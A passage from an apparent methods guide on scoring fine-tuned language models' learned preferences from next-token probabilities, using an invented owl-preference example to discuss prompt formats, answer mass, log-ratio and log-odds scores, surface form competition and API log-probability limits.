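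To find out why, Hanna and Ameisen broke the models' activations down into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the article and made "an" more probable. Switching off such features in examples that a model had answered correctly lowered the probability of "an", and multiplying their strength by five in examples that a model had got wrong raised that probability. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a", which is far more common in English and needs less support from the context.

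Kim and Lee (2026) found a similar mechanism in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters (*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*). They trained a simple linear map to predict the noun from the model's activations just before the article. In the later layers, the noun was among the map's top five predictions in about 90% of cases. They also altered the part of the activations that corresponds to the noun's first sound. At the most effective layers, this switched the article in roughly 84 to 90% of cases.

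These models were smaller than the Qwen-3 model that succeeded in Hanna and Ameisen's test, but Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model's top predictions for the article and the noun were both correct. Their percentages therefore cover cases where the noun was easy to predict. The question about a favourite animal is more open, so the activations before the article may represent several animals at once.

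Neither study fine-tuned a model to favour a noun, so the rise of "an" from 0.12 to 0.37 is only a prediction from the ideal formula. One of Hanna and Ameisen's results suggests that the real shift could be smaller. When they strengthened a planned word's features, the model often wrote the word but seldom wrote "a" or "an". If fine-tuning worked similarly, it might raise "owl" after "an" to 0.81 but leave "an" itself at 0.12. The model would write "an owl" in about 10% of its replies instead of 30%, and a researcher who looked only at the word after "an" would not notice the difference.

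Model size also matters. Most of Tang and colleagues' experiments used a version of Pythia with 160 million parameters, about a quarter the size of the smallest Qwen-3 model. An unchanged probability for "an" in such a small model would be very weak evidence against a preference for owls.

In other languages, the word for "the" can also reveal a preference. The Spanish article depends on grammatical gender, so "el" and "la" separate masculine animal nouns from feminine ones. In French, "le" and "la" both become "l'" before a vowel sound. Hanna and Ameisen had less success with Spanish than with English, but Kim and Lee found that the noun's form affected the article in French and Italian, using a different model for each language. English "the" is spelled the same before every noun, so it doesn't indicate which animal will follow, but it also leaves every animal possible as the next word.

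### Misalignment and misinterpretation

The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, which needs no article. A researcher can therefore label the options A, B, C and D and compare the probabilities of these letters as the first token of the reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can fail.

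In first-token misalignment, the most probable first token is not one of the options. For example, the reply may begin "I believe the answer is A". The word "the" after "My favourite animal is" is the equivalent problem for an open question. Cappelletti and colleagues measured how often the top token was a valid option:

| Model | Exam questions (MMLU) | Science questions (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 2.4% |
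| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 95.7% |

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters can still be useful when those probabilities are low. When Cappelletti and colleagues ignored all other tokens and took the most probable letter, Llama-3.1-8B answered 63.1% of the MMLU questions correctly. With prefilling, which means writing the first words of the reply for the model, it reached 68.4%. But prefilling raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 33.9% to 72.1%, where random guessing would score about 25%. Without prefilling, Gemma's first-token probabilities left out most of what it could show about the answers.

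Researchers could see that Gemma-2-9B's original ranking was poor because exam questions have correct answers. A question about a favourite animal has no correct answer, so an equally poor ranking of animals could easily be mistaken for a preference.

In first-token misinterpretation, the most probable first token looks like an option label but has another role in the sentence. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C", where a scoring program would count the article "A" as choosing option A.

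This could reverse the result of a preference test. Suppose the owl team asks a model to choose between A (owl) and B (dog), and the first token is "A" with a probability of 0.30 and "B" with a probability of 0.20. If 0.18 of the probability of "A" comes from replies such as "A dog would be my choice", only 0.12 is left for option A, and the model favours the dog. Fine-tuning that made the model more likely to answer in full sentences could also raise the probability of "A", and the team might mistake this for a learned preference for owls.

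Open questions have a similar problem, because a reply that begins "Owls are wonderful, but my favourite is the dog" adds to the first-token probability of "Owls".

To estimate how common misinterpretation is, Cappelletti and colleagues counted the different tokens that followed a valid letter and divided this count by the share of valid first tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the result was 4.38 without prefilling and 0.05 with it. Part of this drop came from a larger divisor, since prefilling made valid first tokens about ten times as common. The count itself fell by a factor of about eight. It measures misinterpretation only indirectly, because "A." and "A)" count as different continuations but mean the same thing.

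### What function words carry

A model's activations at a function word can contain a great deal about the coming content word, even though a reader could infer little about it from the function word itself. Zhang, Lin and Li ran 10,000 documents (about 5 million tokens) through Gemma2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into features, to record which features each token ever activated. In a middle layer, the ten most frequent tokens activated about 76% of the features that appeared, and the full stop alone activated 51%. The ten tokens activated 49% in an earlier layer and 68% in a later one.

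These percentages partly reflect how common the tokens are. A token counted as linked to a feature if it activated that feature even once in the documents, so frequent tokens had far more chances. Zhang, Lin and Li also report that the 15 most frequent tokens make up about 23% of their training text. The percentages do not show that "the" activates more features per occurrence than "owl" does, or that the features it activates help to predict the next word.

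The evidence for prediction comes from individual cases. In the instruction "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?", features for speaking Chinese and for Russia first became active at the words "Chinese" and "Russia", then again at later function tokens, including "the" and the line break just before the reply. When the researchers artificially activated the Russia feature at that line break, the model answered "Russia" when asked where Mount Fuji is. With the same change, it named Moscow State University when asked to name a university.

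These interventions show that activations at a function token can determine the content of the answer. But function tokens may not be special in this respect. The line break was also the last token before the reply, and a content word in the same place might have had the same effect.

The owl team can compare the two models most directly right after "the", where the probability of "owl" is 0.02 in the reference model and 0.30 in the fine-tuned one. If the team can read activations, those at "the" are also worth examining, because the model uses them to compute the probabilities for the next word. The activations one token earlier, at "is", may already contain information about the animal, as Kim and Lee found for nouns after "a" and "an", even though the probabilities there show only that an article is likely.

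## Wording the prompt so that the next token is the answer

The owl team can compare the probabilities 0.02 and 0.30 only if its prompt ends just before the animal's name. Researchers can arrange this in several ways, and the choice depends mostly on whether the model is a base or chat model.

| Format | Example | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence prefix | "My favourite animal is the" | Base models |
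| Question with an instruction | "What is your favourite animal? Answer in one word." | Chat models |
| Prefilled reply | The same question, with the reply already begun as "My favourite animal is the" | Chat models |
| Lettered options | "Which animal do you prefer, A (owl) or B (dog)? Answer A or B." | Chat models, and base models that see a worked example first |
| Restricted vocabulary | Any of these, with every token outside the options excluded | Both |

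### A sentence that stops after the article

Tang and colleagues adapted questions from an earlier study of chat models to test base models. Plain questions would have failed because base models with 160 million parameters do not give clean one-word answers, so they rewrote the questions as unfinished sentences, such as "My favorite animal is the" and "There is no creature I admire more than the". A singular noun in lower case fits after these words, so they could read the probability of one token instead of adding up the probabilities of "Owl", "owls" and other variants. They averaged this probability over 50 sentences.

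The prompt should not end with a space. In models such as Pythia, the usual token for a word in mid-sentence includes the space before it, so a prompt that already ends in a space makes that token unlikely.

This format assumes that every answer is a single token that can follow "the". Tang and colleagues considered 98 animals and chose their targets from the 46 that were single tokens. For "red panda" or "snow leopard", the researcher has to start with the probability of "red" or "snow" and use the chain rule for the rest of the name.

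Ending the prompt with an article also favours some answers over others. "My favourite country is the" suits the Netherlands and the Philippines but not France or Japan, and names of colours rarely follow "the". A prefix ending in "an" is worse because it nearly rules out every animal whose name begins with a consonant sound, such as "dog" or "cat". It also hides any change in the probability of "an" itself, which made up about two-fifths of the owl's log-ratio in the earlier invented example.

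### A question with a one-word instruction

A chat model can take the question unchanged, with an instruction such as "Answer in one word". The model then writes the whole reply, so the researcher does not influence its opening words. Because the answer comes at the start of the reply, it may have a capital letter and no leading space, so the researcher again needs to add up the probabilities of the spelling variants.

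The format depends on the model following the instruction with its first token, which some models do more reliably than others. Cappelletti and colleagues tested a similar instruction, "Please answer only with" followed by the list of options, on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. They took the most probable option at the first token as the model's answer. Averaged over the 14 sets, the instruction raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B by about 23 percentage points but lowered that of Ministral-8B by about 4.

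An instruction to use one word also discourages longer names. A model that would otherwise write "red panda" might write "Panda" or choose another animal.

### Prefilling the reply

With prefilling, the question stays in the user's message and the researcher writes the first words of the reply, directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model predicts the next token from both the question and these words. A prefix such as "My favourite animal is the" therefore gives a chat model an unfinished sentence to complete, like the prompts used with base models.

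Cappelletti and colleagues tested prefilling on eight instruction-tuned models with the same 14 benchmarks. Their standard prefix was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Average accuracy rose for every model, by between 1.8 points (Ministral-8B) and 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B). Gemma-2-9B made the large gain on the MMLU exam questions mentioned earlier because, without the prefix, it always began its reply with "The", which was never a valid option. With the prefix, its most probable first token was a valid option for 99.2% of the questions.

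The instruction alone brought Gemma-2-9B to within two percentage points of its prefilled accuracy on MMLU, so prefilling was not essential for that model. But prefilling also helped on average where the instruction made results worse, as with Ministral-8B.

Prefilling did not always help. It lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy on a set of questions about moral choices from 77.5% to 64.3%. Part of that drop came from the wording of the prefix, since accuracy averaged 70.4% over ten wordings. Even with the prefix, Phi-4-14B's most probable token was a valid option on only 41.2% of MMLU questions. Answer prefixes have also done less well in simulated surveys, which a later section covers.

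Because all 14 benchmarks have correct answers, these gains are evidence that the prefix improved the measurement. A question about favourite animals has no correct answer, so if a prefix moves the owl from fifth place to first, the result alone does not show whether the new ranking is better.

The main risk is that the model would rarely have begun its reply with the researcher's words. Writing o for an opening, the probability that a reply to prompt x names the animal a is

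P(a | x) = sum over openings o of P(o | x) × P(a | x, o)

Prefilling measures P(a | x, o) for one opening and doesn't account for how common that opening is. In a variant of the invented example, suppose the fine-tuned model begins 5% of its replies with "My favourite animal is the" and names the owl in 30% of those. It begins the other 95% with "As an AI, I don't have favourites, but" and names the owl in 2% of those. Prefilling the first opening gives 30%, but the model names the owl in only 3.4% of its free replies (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.034).

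The team can check for this by using the chain rule to calculate the prefix's probability in both models. It can also sample replies from the reference model and use their most common opening as the prefix.

### Lettered options

Lettered options suit opinions on disputed values, because a single letter can stand for an answer of any length.

Lettered answer choices and a worked example concentrate the probability on valid answers. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) added up the probability of all the answer choices under several prompt formats. When the prompt listed the choices with letters and included one worked example, the total was close to 100% for every model tested. For stronger models of the time, such as text-davinci-003, it was close to 100% even without the worked example.

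A higher total does not guarantee better answers, as that paper's title states. The model also has to connect each letter with its option, which small models often fail to do. A model may favour a letter or a position regardless of which option it stands for, so the owl has to appear equally often as A and as B (discussed further in the section on varying the prompts). The letter "A" may also be the article at the start of a sentence, which is the misinterpretation problem described earlier.

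Even without these problems, the test measures preferences only among the named options, as in the two-option tests described earlier. A model could choose the owl in every pair tested and still name the octopus whenever it is asked an open-ended question.

### Restricting the vocabulary

Software can force a model to answer with one of the listed options by setting the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. This works with both base and chat models because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, includes it among several ways of obtaining a closed answer.

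When each option is a single token, restricting the model to those options only rescales their original probabilities to sum to one. If "owl" was twice as probable as "dog" before the restriction, it still is afterwards. A researcher who has the full distribution therefore gains nothing from the restriction, and can't tell from the rescaled probabilities how much probability the options had in total before it.

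When an answer has more than one token, the restriction can change the ranking. Suppose the options are "owl" and "red panda". "Owl" and "red" each have a probability of 0.02, and "panda" follows "red" half the time. The complete answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, so the owl's share is two-thirds. Software that applies the restriction one token at a time gives "owl" and "red" equal shares at the first step. After "red", only "panda" remains, so its probability becomes 1 and the owl's share falls to one-half.

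A short list of options can also miss other ways of giving the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes how different words for one concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for the same probability. If fine-tuning had taught the model to write "barn owl", much of the increase in probability would go to "barn", and comparing only "owl" and "dog" would miss it.

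### Reading probabilities or asking the model

A researcher could ask the model to judge its own answers, for example with "Which animal would you be most likely to name?", instead of measuring how probable "owl" is as an answer. Linguists call such questions metalinguistic because they are about language. Most comparisons of the two methods concern grammar and meaning, where researchers know which sentence is better.

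*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares a direct and a metalinguistic method of measuring a model's predictions, and later work builds on this comparison. In one example, the direct method compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The metalinguistic method compares the same two probabilities after a prompt that quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next. If a model's answers about its own predictions were perfectly accurate, the two methods would give identical results.

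Hu and Levy tested six models that are now old, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between two last words, judging one sentence, and comparing two sentences. Direct measurement of probabilities nearly always did best. One exception was a small test in Chinese, where GPT-3.5 chose the better of two sentences about 60% of the time by direct measurement and 80% when asked. Direct measurement and asking also agreed less as the wording and the task moved further from plain next-word prediction.

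Later work has linked the result to model size. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) attributes the gap between direct measurement and asking to the extra difficulty of understanding and answering the question, which affects small models most. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on grammar. Direct measurement was more accurate than asking below 70 billion parameters and less accurate from 70 billion upwards.

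Both methods were fairly accurate in that study, but they often disagreed about individual sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. To test whether a model's answers about sentences reflect its own probabilities in particular, Song and colleagues compared the answers with those probabilities and with the probabilities of other models. Some of these models were nearly identical to the first, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. The answers matched the near-identical model's probabilities about as well as the model's own. A model's statement about which sentence is better is therefore not a reliable report of its own probabilities, even when the statement is correct.

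Two studies from 2026 found cases where asking the model did better. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested whether models infer "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good", as many listeners do. Asking usually produced this inference more often than comparing the probabilities of the two possible conclusions, especially in the Qwen2 family. However, the sentence with "not" is one word longer, which tends to lower its probability, so the comparison may have been at a disadvantage.

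In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) studied emphasis in 17 recent models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a better answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Direct measurement beat chance in every model and was the better method in small ones. In the larger Gemma 4 models, showing both sentences and asking for A or B worked much better, with up to 95.3% accuracy.

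Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write capitals or bold type for emphasis unprompted, so the probabilities of such sentences are low and noisy. When the question includes the sentences, the model only has to choose between them. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual emphasis with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Direct measurement lost more accuracy than the A-or-B choice, which is consistent with this explanation.

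Direct measurement has an advantage for learned preferences that it lacks in these studies, because a learned preference is by definition a change in how probable an answer is. The probability of "owl" after "What is your favourite animal?" is therefore the quantity to measure, and the model's statement about what it would say is only indirect evidence of it. Pasternak's result matters more for disputed values, where the answers may be whole sentences that the model would never word exactly that way.

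Direct measurement sometimes cannot separate the answers because they use the same word. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) tests whether a model takes an ambiguous "he" to mean John or Bill. The next token is "he" in both cases, so its probability doesn't show which reading the model favors, and the researcher has to ask the model whom "he" refers to. The same problem would arise if both sides of a dispute could answer "freedom" but mean different things.

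### Checking the answer mass

Whatever the format, the researcher should calculate the answer mass for each prompt. This is the total probability of all tokens that count as an answer at the position being read:

M(x) = sum of P(a | x) over all acceptable answers a, in all their spellings

The mass limits what a renormalised share can show about the model's replies. Let q be the owl's share of the answer mass, and suppose that a reply which begins with an animal's name keeps to that answer. Then the fraction of all replies that name the owl as the favourite lies between

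M × q and M × q + (1 − M)

The lower limit applies if no other reply names the owl, and the upper limit if they all do. With a share of 40%, the fraction is between 38% and 43% if the mass is 0.95, but between 0.4% and 99.4% if the mass is 0.01.

Suppose the owl team asks its three models "What is your favourite animal?" with no instruction or prefix. For each model, 1% of replies begin with an animal's name and the other 99% begin with "My favourite animal is the".

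| | Reference model | Fine-tuned model | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Owl" as first token | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Other animals as first token | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Answer mass | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Owl's share of the answer mass | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| "owl" after "My favourite animal is the" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Replies that name the owl | 2.1% | 29.8% | 2.4% |

*Invented numbers. The last row is the first row plus 0.99 times the row above the last.*

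The replies show that the fine-tuned model has learned to prefer owls and the matched control has not. The renormalised shares suggest the opposite. These shares come from a rare kind of reply, in which a change of three in a thousand can quadruple the owl's share.

When the mass is small, listing the 20 most probable tokens usually shows why. If "My" or "The" is at the top, a prefix that includes that word may fix this. If the list contains quotation marks or line breaks, the prompt's formatting probably needs to change. An instruction to answer in one word might raise the mass from 0.01 to 0.80, and a prefilled reply might raise it to 0.90 (these figures are also invented). The team should choose between wordings by their answer mass and by how natural they are for the reference model. Choosing the wording that gives the largest owl effect would bias the result.

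The sum has to include every acceptable answer, not only those the researcher is studying. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia models of Tang and colleagues, the candidate animals each had a probability between 0.11% and 1.24% before fine-tuning, even when the prompt ended with "the". The six animals they selected therefore had a combined probability of less than 8%. Some of the remaining probability was on other animals, which are equally good answers, and some was on continuations such as "the one that", which are not answers yet.

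The team should report the probability mass on the answer tokens for each prompt and each model, because fine-tuning can change how often a reply begins with an answer. The right cut-off depends on the study, but the limits above give a guide. At a mass of 0.90, the replies that don't begin with an answer leave a range of 10 percentage points in the result. That range is small compared with a rise from 2% to 30%, but far too wide to establish a rise from 2% to 4%.

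## Turning token probabilities into a preference score

The owl team ends the prompt where the answer begins and gets two next-token distributions, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the reference model. To get a score, the team has to find every token or token sequence that means "owl", add up their probabilities for each model, and express the change between the models as one number.

### Adding up the forms of an answer

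For one prompt and one answer, the calculation goes as follows:

1. List the accepted forms of the answer, including capitals, plurals, versions with and without a leading space, and longer names such as "barn owl".
2. Use the chain rule to calculate the probability of any form with several tokens.
3. Check that no form's probability already includes another's.
4. Add the probabilities of the forms.
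5. Repeat the calculation for the reference model with the same list, and compare the totals.

Sampling a few dozen replies from each model will usually reveal forms that nobody thought of, such as "snowy owl", and may also reveal names that begin with the right word but mean something else, such as "owl monkey".

The third step matters because a token's probability includes all the possible continuations of that token. If the tokeniser splits "owls" into "owl" and "s", the probability of "owl" already includes that of "owls", and adding "owls" separately would count it twice. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that, for this reason, word probabilities calculated by multiplying token probabilities can add up to more than one.

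Pimentel and Meister give a simple rule for avoiding the overlap, which is to drop any form that begins with another form on the list. This removes "owls" but leaves words such as "owlet" in the total. They also give an exact formula, which counts "owl" only when the word ends there:

P(the word "owl" | x) = P(the token "owl" | x) × B(x, "owl") / B(x)

Here B is the total probability, after the given text, of all tokens that begin a new word or end the text. This formula keeps "owl" and "owls" from overlapping, so the team can add their probabilities. Punctuation has to count as the beginning of a new word, because otherwise the formula would not count "owl" followed by a full stop as "owl".

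Suppose the owl team has made this correction and reads the probabilities after "My favourite animal is the".

| Form | Reference model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "owl" | 0.0160 | 0.24 |
| "Owl" | 0.0007 | 0.01 |
| "owls" | 0.0007 | 0.01 |
| "barn", then "owl" | 0.0167 × 0.16 = 0.0027 | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 |
| Total | 0.02 | 0.30 |

*Invented numbers, rounded. Every form has a leading space.*

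The totals are the probabilities of 0.02 and 0.30 from the earlier sections. "Barn owl" shows why the score for a long name must include all its tokens. The log-ratio of "barn" is only 1.10, because the token can also begin "barn swallow" or "barn cat", which the training did not favour. The log-ratio of "owl" after "barn" is 1.61. The two sum to 2.71, the same as for the other forms.

In this example, the team could have measured only the token "owl" and found the same log-ratio, because every form became 15 times as probable. But real training data may contain one form more often than others. If "barn owl" were the only form in the data, fine-tuning might halve the probability of "owl" from 0.016 to 0.008 and raise that of "barn owl" by the same 0.008. The total would stay at 0.02, but the log-ratio of "owl" alone would be −0.69, and the team might conclude that the model's preference for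 owls had weakened.

### From two totals to one score

The simplest score is the difference between the totals, 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. The log-ratio is log(0.30 / 0.02) = log 15 = 2.71. The change in log-odds compares the answer with everything else the model might have written:

log-odds shift = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p_ref / (1 − p_ref))

The odds of the owl rise from 0.02/0.98 to 0.30/0.70, which is a factor of 21, so the shift is log 21 = 3.04.

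The team could also compare the owl with one other animal. The probability of "fox" falls from 0.10 to 0.071, a log-ratio of −0.34. Subtracting this from the owl's log-ratio of 2.71 gives 3.04 (calculated from unrounded values), the same as the log-odds shift.

Rearranging the formula shows why they agree:

log-odds shift = log(p / p_ref) − log((1 − p) / (1 − p_ref))

The last term is the log-ratio of everything except the owl, taken together. In this example, training multiplies the weight of owl replies by 21 and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the probability of every other reply falls by the same factor of 1.4. The fox's log-ratio therefore equals the last term. Under the ideal formula for post-training, the difference between the owl's and the fox's log-ratios is also proportional to the difference in their rewards.

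The two scores differ if the probabilities of the other answers do not all change by the same factor. Suppose the training data favoured woodland animals, so that "fox" rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while "owl" still reaches 0.30. The owl's log-odds shift is still 3.04, but its log-ratio exceeds the fox's by only 2.01. If the probabilities of the remaining animals all fall by the same factor, the owl's log-ratio exceeds each of theirs by 3.27. The result of a comparison with a single animal therefore depends on which animal the team picks, so the team should choose it before seeing the results.

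The two scores also disagree when fine-tuning changes how often the reply begins with an answer. Suppose the answer mass rises from 0.50 to 0.95 and every animal's probability rises in proportion, so the owl goes from 0.02 to 0.038 and the fox from 0.10 to 0.19. The difference between their log-ratios is zero, which is correct because the relative preferences haven't changed, but the owl's log-odds rise by 0.66.

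To avoid this, the team can calculate the odds among acceptable answers only. With M for the answer mass, these odds are

p / (M − p)

Here the odds are the same before fine-tuning (0.02/0.48) and afterwards (0.038/0.912). This version of the log-odds shift is positive exactly when the answer's share of the answer mass has risen, so it matches the definition of a learned preference. In the main example, if the answer mass is 0.86 in the reference model and 0.90 in the fine-tuned model, the odds among animals rise from 0.02/0.84 to 0.30/0.60, again a factor of 21.

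### Which score to use

| Score | Owl example | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | +0.28 | Estimating how many more replies will name the owl | Misses changes in rare answers |
| Log-odds shift | 3.04 | Comparing effects that start from different probabilities | Exaggerates changes in rare answers |
| Log-ratio | 2.71 | Comparing answers to the same prompt, and adding up tokens | Has a ceiling for common answers, and exaggerates changes in rare ones |
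| Rank | 12th to 1st | A quick check of which answer comes out on top | Ignores the size of the gaps |

*Invented numbers.*

The same training can change an answer's probability by very different amounts, depending on its starting probability. A log-odds shift of 3.04 takes an answer from 0.02 to 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.95, or from 0.0001 to 0.0021, so the probability difference ranges from 0.002 to 0.45. Knowing what users will notice requires the probability difference, but comparing the strength of the training requires the log-odds shift, which is the same in all three cases.

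The log-ratio has less room to rise when an answer starts out likely, because no probability can exceed one. An answer that starts at 0.50 can at most double, so its log-ratio can't go above 0.69. The rise from 0.50 to 0.95 gives a log-ratio of 0.64, while the rise from 0.02 to 0.30 gives 2.71.

An answer's rank can change even if its own probability doesn't. If two animals have almost the same probability, a tiny shift in one can swap their ranks, but an answer that rises from 0.30 to 0.80 may keep the same rank because it was already first.

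The log-ratio is least reliable as a guide to behaviour when the answer is very rare. Suppose that fine-tuning also raises the probability of "axolotl" from 0.000001 to 0.00002. Its log-ratio is 3.00, higher than the owl's 2.71, although the change adds only about one "axolotl" answer per 53,000 replies. The log-odds shift has the same problem, because it almost equals the log-ratio when both probabilities are small. A researcher who sorts the whole vocabulary by log-ratio will therefore often find obscure tokens at the top.

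As a simple precaution, researchers can report the two probabilities next to every log-ratio. When searching the whole vocabulary, they can multiply each log-ratio by the token's probability in the fine-tuned model to get that token's contribution to the KL divergence. The owl's contribution is 0.30 × 2.71 = 0.81, and the axolotl's is 0.00006.

When the answers are whole sentences, such as two opinions on a disputed value, their length can also affect the score. Within a single model, the usual correction is to average the log-probability per token. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this works partly because the number of tokens is a rough measure of how improbable a wording is in general. A log-ratio needs this correction less because it compares the same sentence, with the same number of tokens, in two models. But changes in style can add up more over a longer sentence, so the two answers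 should be similar in length and tone.

### Surface form competition

In multiple-choice tests, different wordings of one answer also compete for probability, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. In one of their examples, the question is what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but the model also gives probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. "Whirlpool bath" may then get less probability than a wrong option such as "puddle", even though the model gives most of its probability to words for a kind of bath.

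Their correction, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI), divides the answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral text:

PMI score of a = log(P(a | x) / P(a | neutral text))

For example, a model might have to choose whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". The neutral text is "because". If "it was 3 AM" is unlikely after "because" alone but much more likely after "The bar closed because", it gets a high score even though its probability is still low.

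Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. It came first or tied for first on about 63 to 87% of the sets, depending on the model's size. On one set of science questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% with plain probabilities, 43.8% with an average per token, and 58.0% with PMI. The method also had clear failures, such as on a test of choosing the most natural continuation of a text, where the same model scored 53.5% with PMI and 77.2% with the average per token.

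To test whether competition was the cause, they reversed some questions, so that the model scored the same sentence after different options. Two correct options could no longer take probability from each other. In the original direction, replacing "3 AM" with "3:30 AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to about −20. In the reversed direction, both versions gave about −12. Plain probabilities also did about as well on the reversed questions as PMI did on the originals, which supports their explanation.

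Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues replied in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They pointed out that a gain in accuracy does not show that competition was the problem, and they worked out when competition could matter at all. Write M for the total probability of the listed options. Competition cannot change which option wins if

1 − M < P(most probable option) − P(second most probable option)

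If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of it went to other ways of writing "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

When the prompt showed the options and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models. PMI helped when the prompt did not show the options, but it generally made the strongest models less accurate when the options were shown. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend PMI without listed options for base models, and plain probabilities with lettered options for instruction-tuned models. They also note that PMI creates a new kind of competition, because an answer that suits many questions gets a lower score on each.

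These models are all old, but the problem remains. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) illustrates it with the question "Who barks?" and a vocabulary of three words. "Dog" and "puppy" each have a probability of 0.3 and "cat" has 0.4, so "cat" has the highest probability even though the two words for a dog total 0.6. The paper addresses this by scoring the question given the answer, much like the reversed questions above. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) instead relies on prompt design, using consistent formatting and leading spaces that match natural text.

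In a study of learned preferences, comparing with the reference model already corrects for much of what PMI was designed to correct. If "whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, it is rare in both models, and the log-ratio cancels out its rarity. Fine-tuning can still move probability between forms of the same answer, as in the "barn owl" case, but adding up the probabilities of those forms removes most of this problem.

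The inequality from Wiegreffe and colleagues can still show whether forms that the owl team missed could change the top answer. Suppose that in the fine-tuned model the owl has a probability of 0.30, the dog is second with 0.14, and the answer mass is 0.90. The missing 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.16, so no missed spelling of "dog" could put it ahead of the owl.

A similar argument bounds the change between the models. The reference model has a probability of 0.02 on the listed forms of "owl" and 0.14 outside the answer mass. In the worst case, all of that 0.14 belongs to forms of "owl" missing from the list, and the fine-tuned model puts no probability on such forms. The probability of "owl" would then have risen from 0.16 to 0.30, a log-odds shift of 0.81 instead of 3.04, so the effect would be much smaller but still present.

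PMI can also be used to check whether fine-tuning made "owl" more probable on this prompt in particular or almost everywhere. The change in an answer's PMI between two models equals its log-ratio on the question minus its log-ratio on the neutral text. If "owl" also became three times as probable after a bare "the", the change in PMI would be 2.71 − 1.10 = 1.61.

### Which models give access to their probabilities

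A team that runs an open model on its own computers can read the full next-token distribution. Users of a hosted model have to send requests through the provider's API, and many APIs return only a few log-probabilities or none.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed OpenRouter, which passes requests on to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 model endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. The models behind them included all those available from xAI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight families such as Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. Fireworks AI and Azure returned log-probabilities for the 5 most probable tokens, xAI for 8, and the others for 20. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that OpenAI's API returns only the top 20.

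OpenAI's most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, was released on 3 September 2026 and supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). GPT-4.1 is still listed in OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, which warns that the available settings differ between models.

For the models in between, users report mixed support. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer could get the top five log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for more than the top one. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun to return the top 20, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Since support can change without notice, a researcher should send a test request before designing a study around a hosted model.

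### Answers missing from the list

When an answer is not on a short list, *BanglaSocialBench* (2026), a test of how models choose pronouns in Bangladeshi social situations, gives it a probability of zero and rescales the other probabilities. This is a reasonable way to find the most probable option, but it makes a log-ratio impossible to calculate because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

When a token is missing from the list, Chauvin and colleagues use the lowest log-probability on the list, since the true value cannot be higher. A preference score calculated this way is a limit, not an exact value. Suppose that, on another prompt, the reference model's list ends at a probability of 0.004 without including "owl", and the fine-tuned model gives "owl" 0.30. The log-ratio is then at least log(0.30 / 0.004) = 4.32. If "owl" is missing from both lists, the team learns almost nothing about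 the change.

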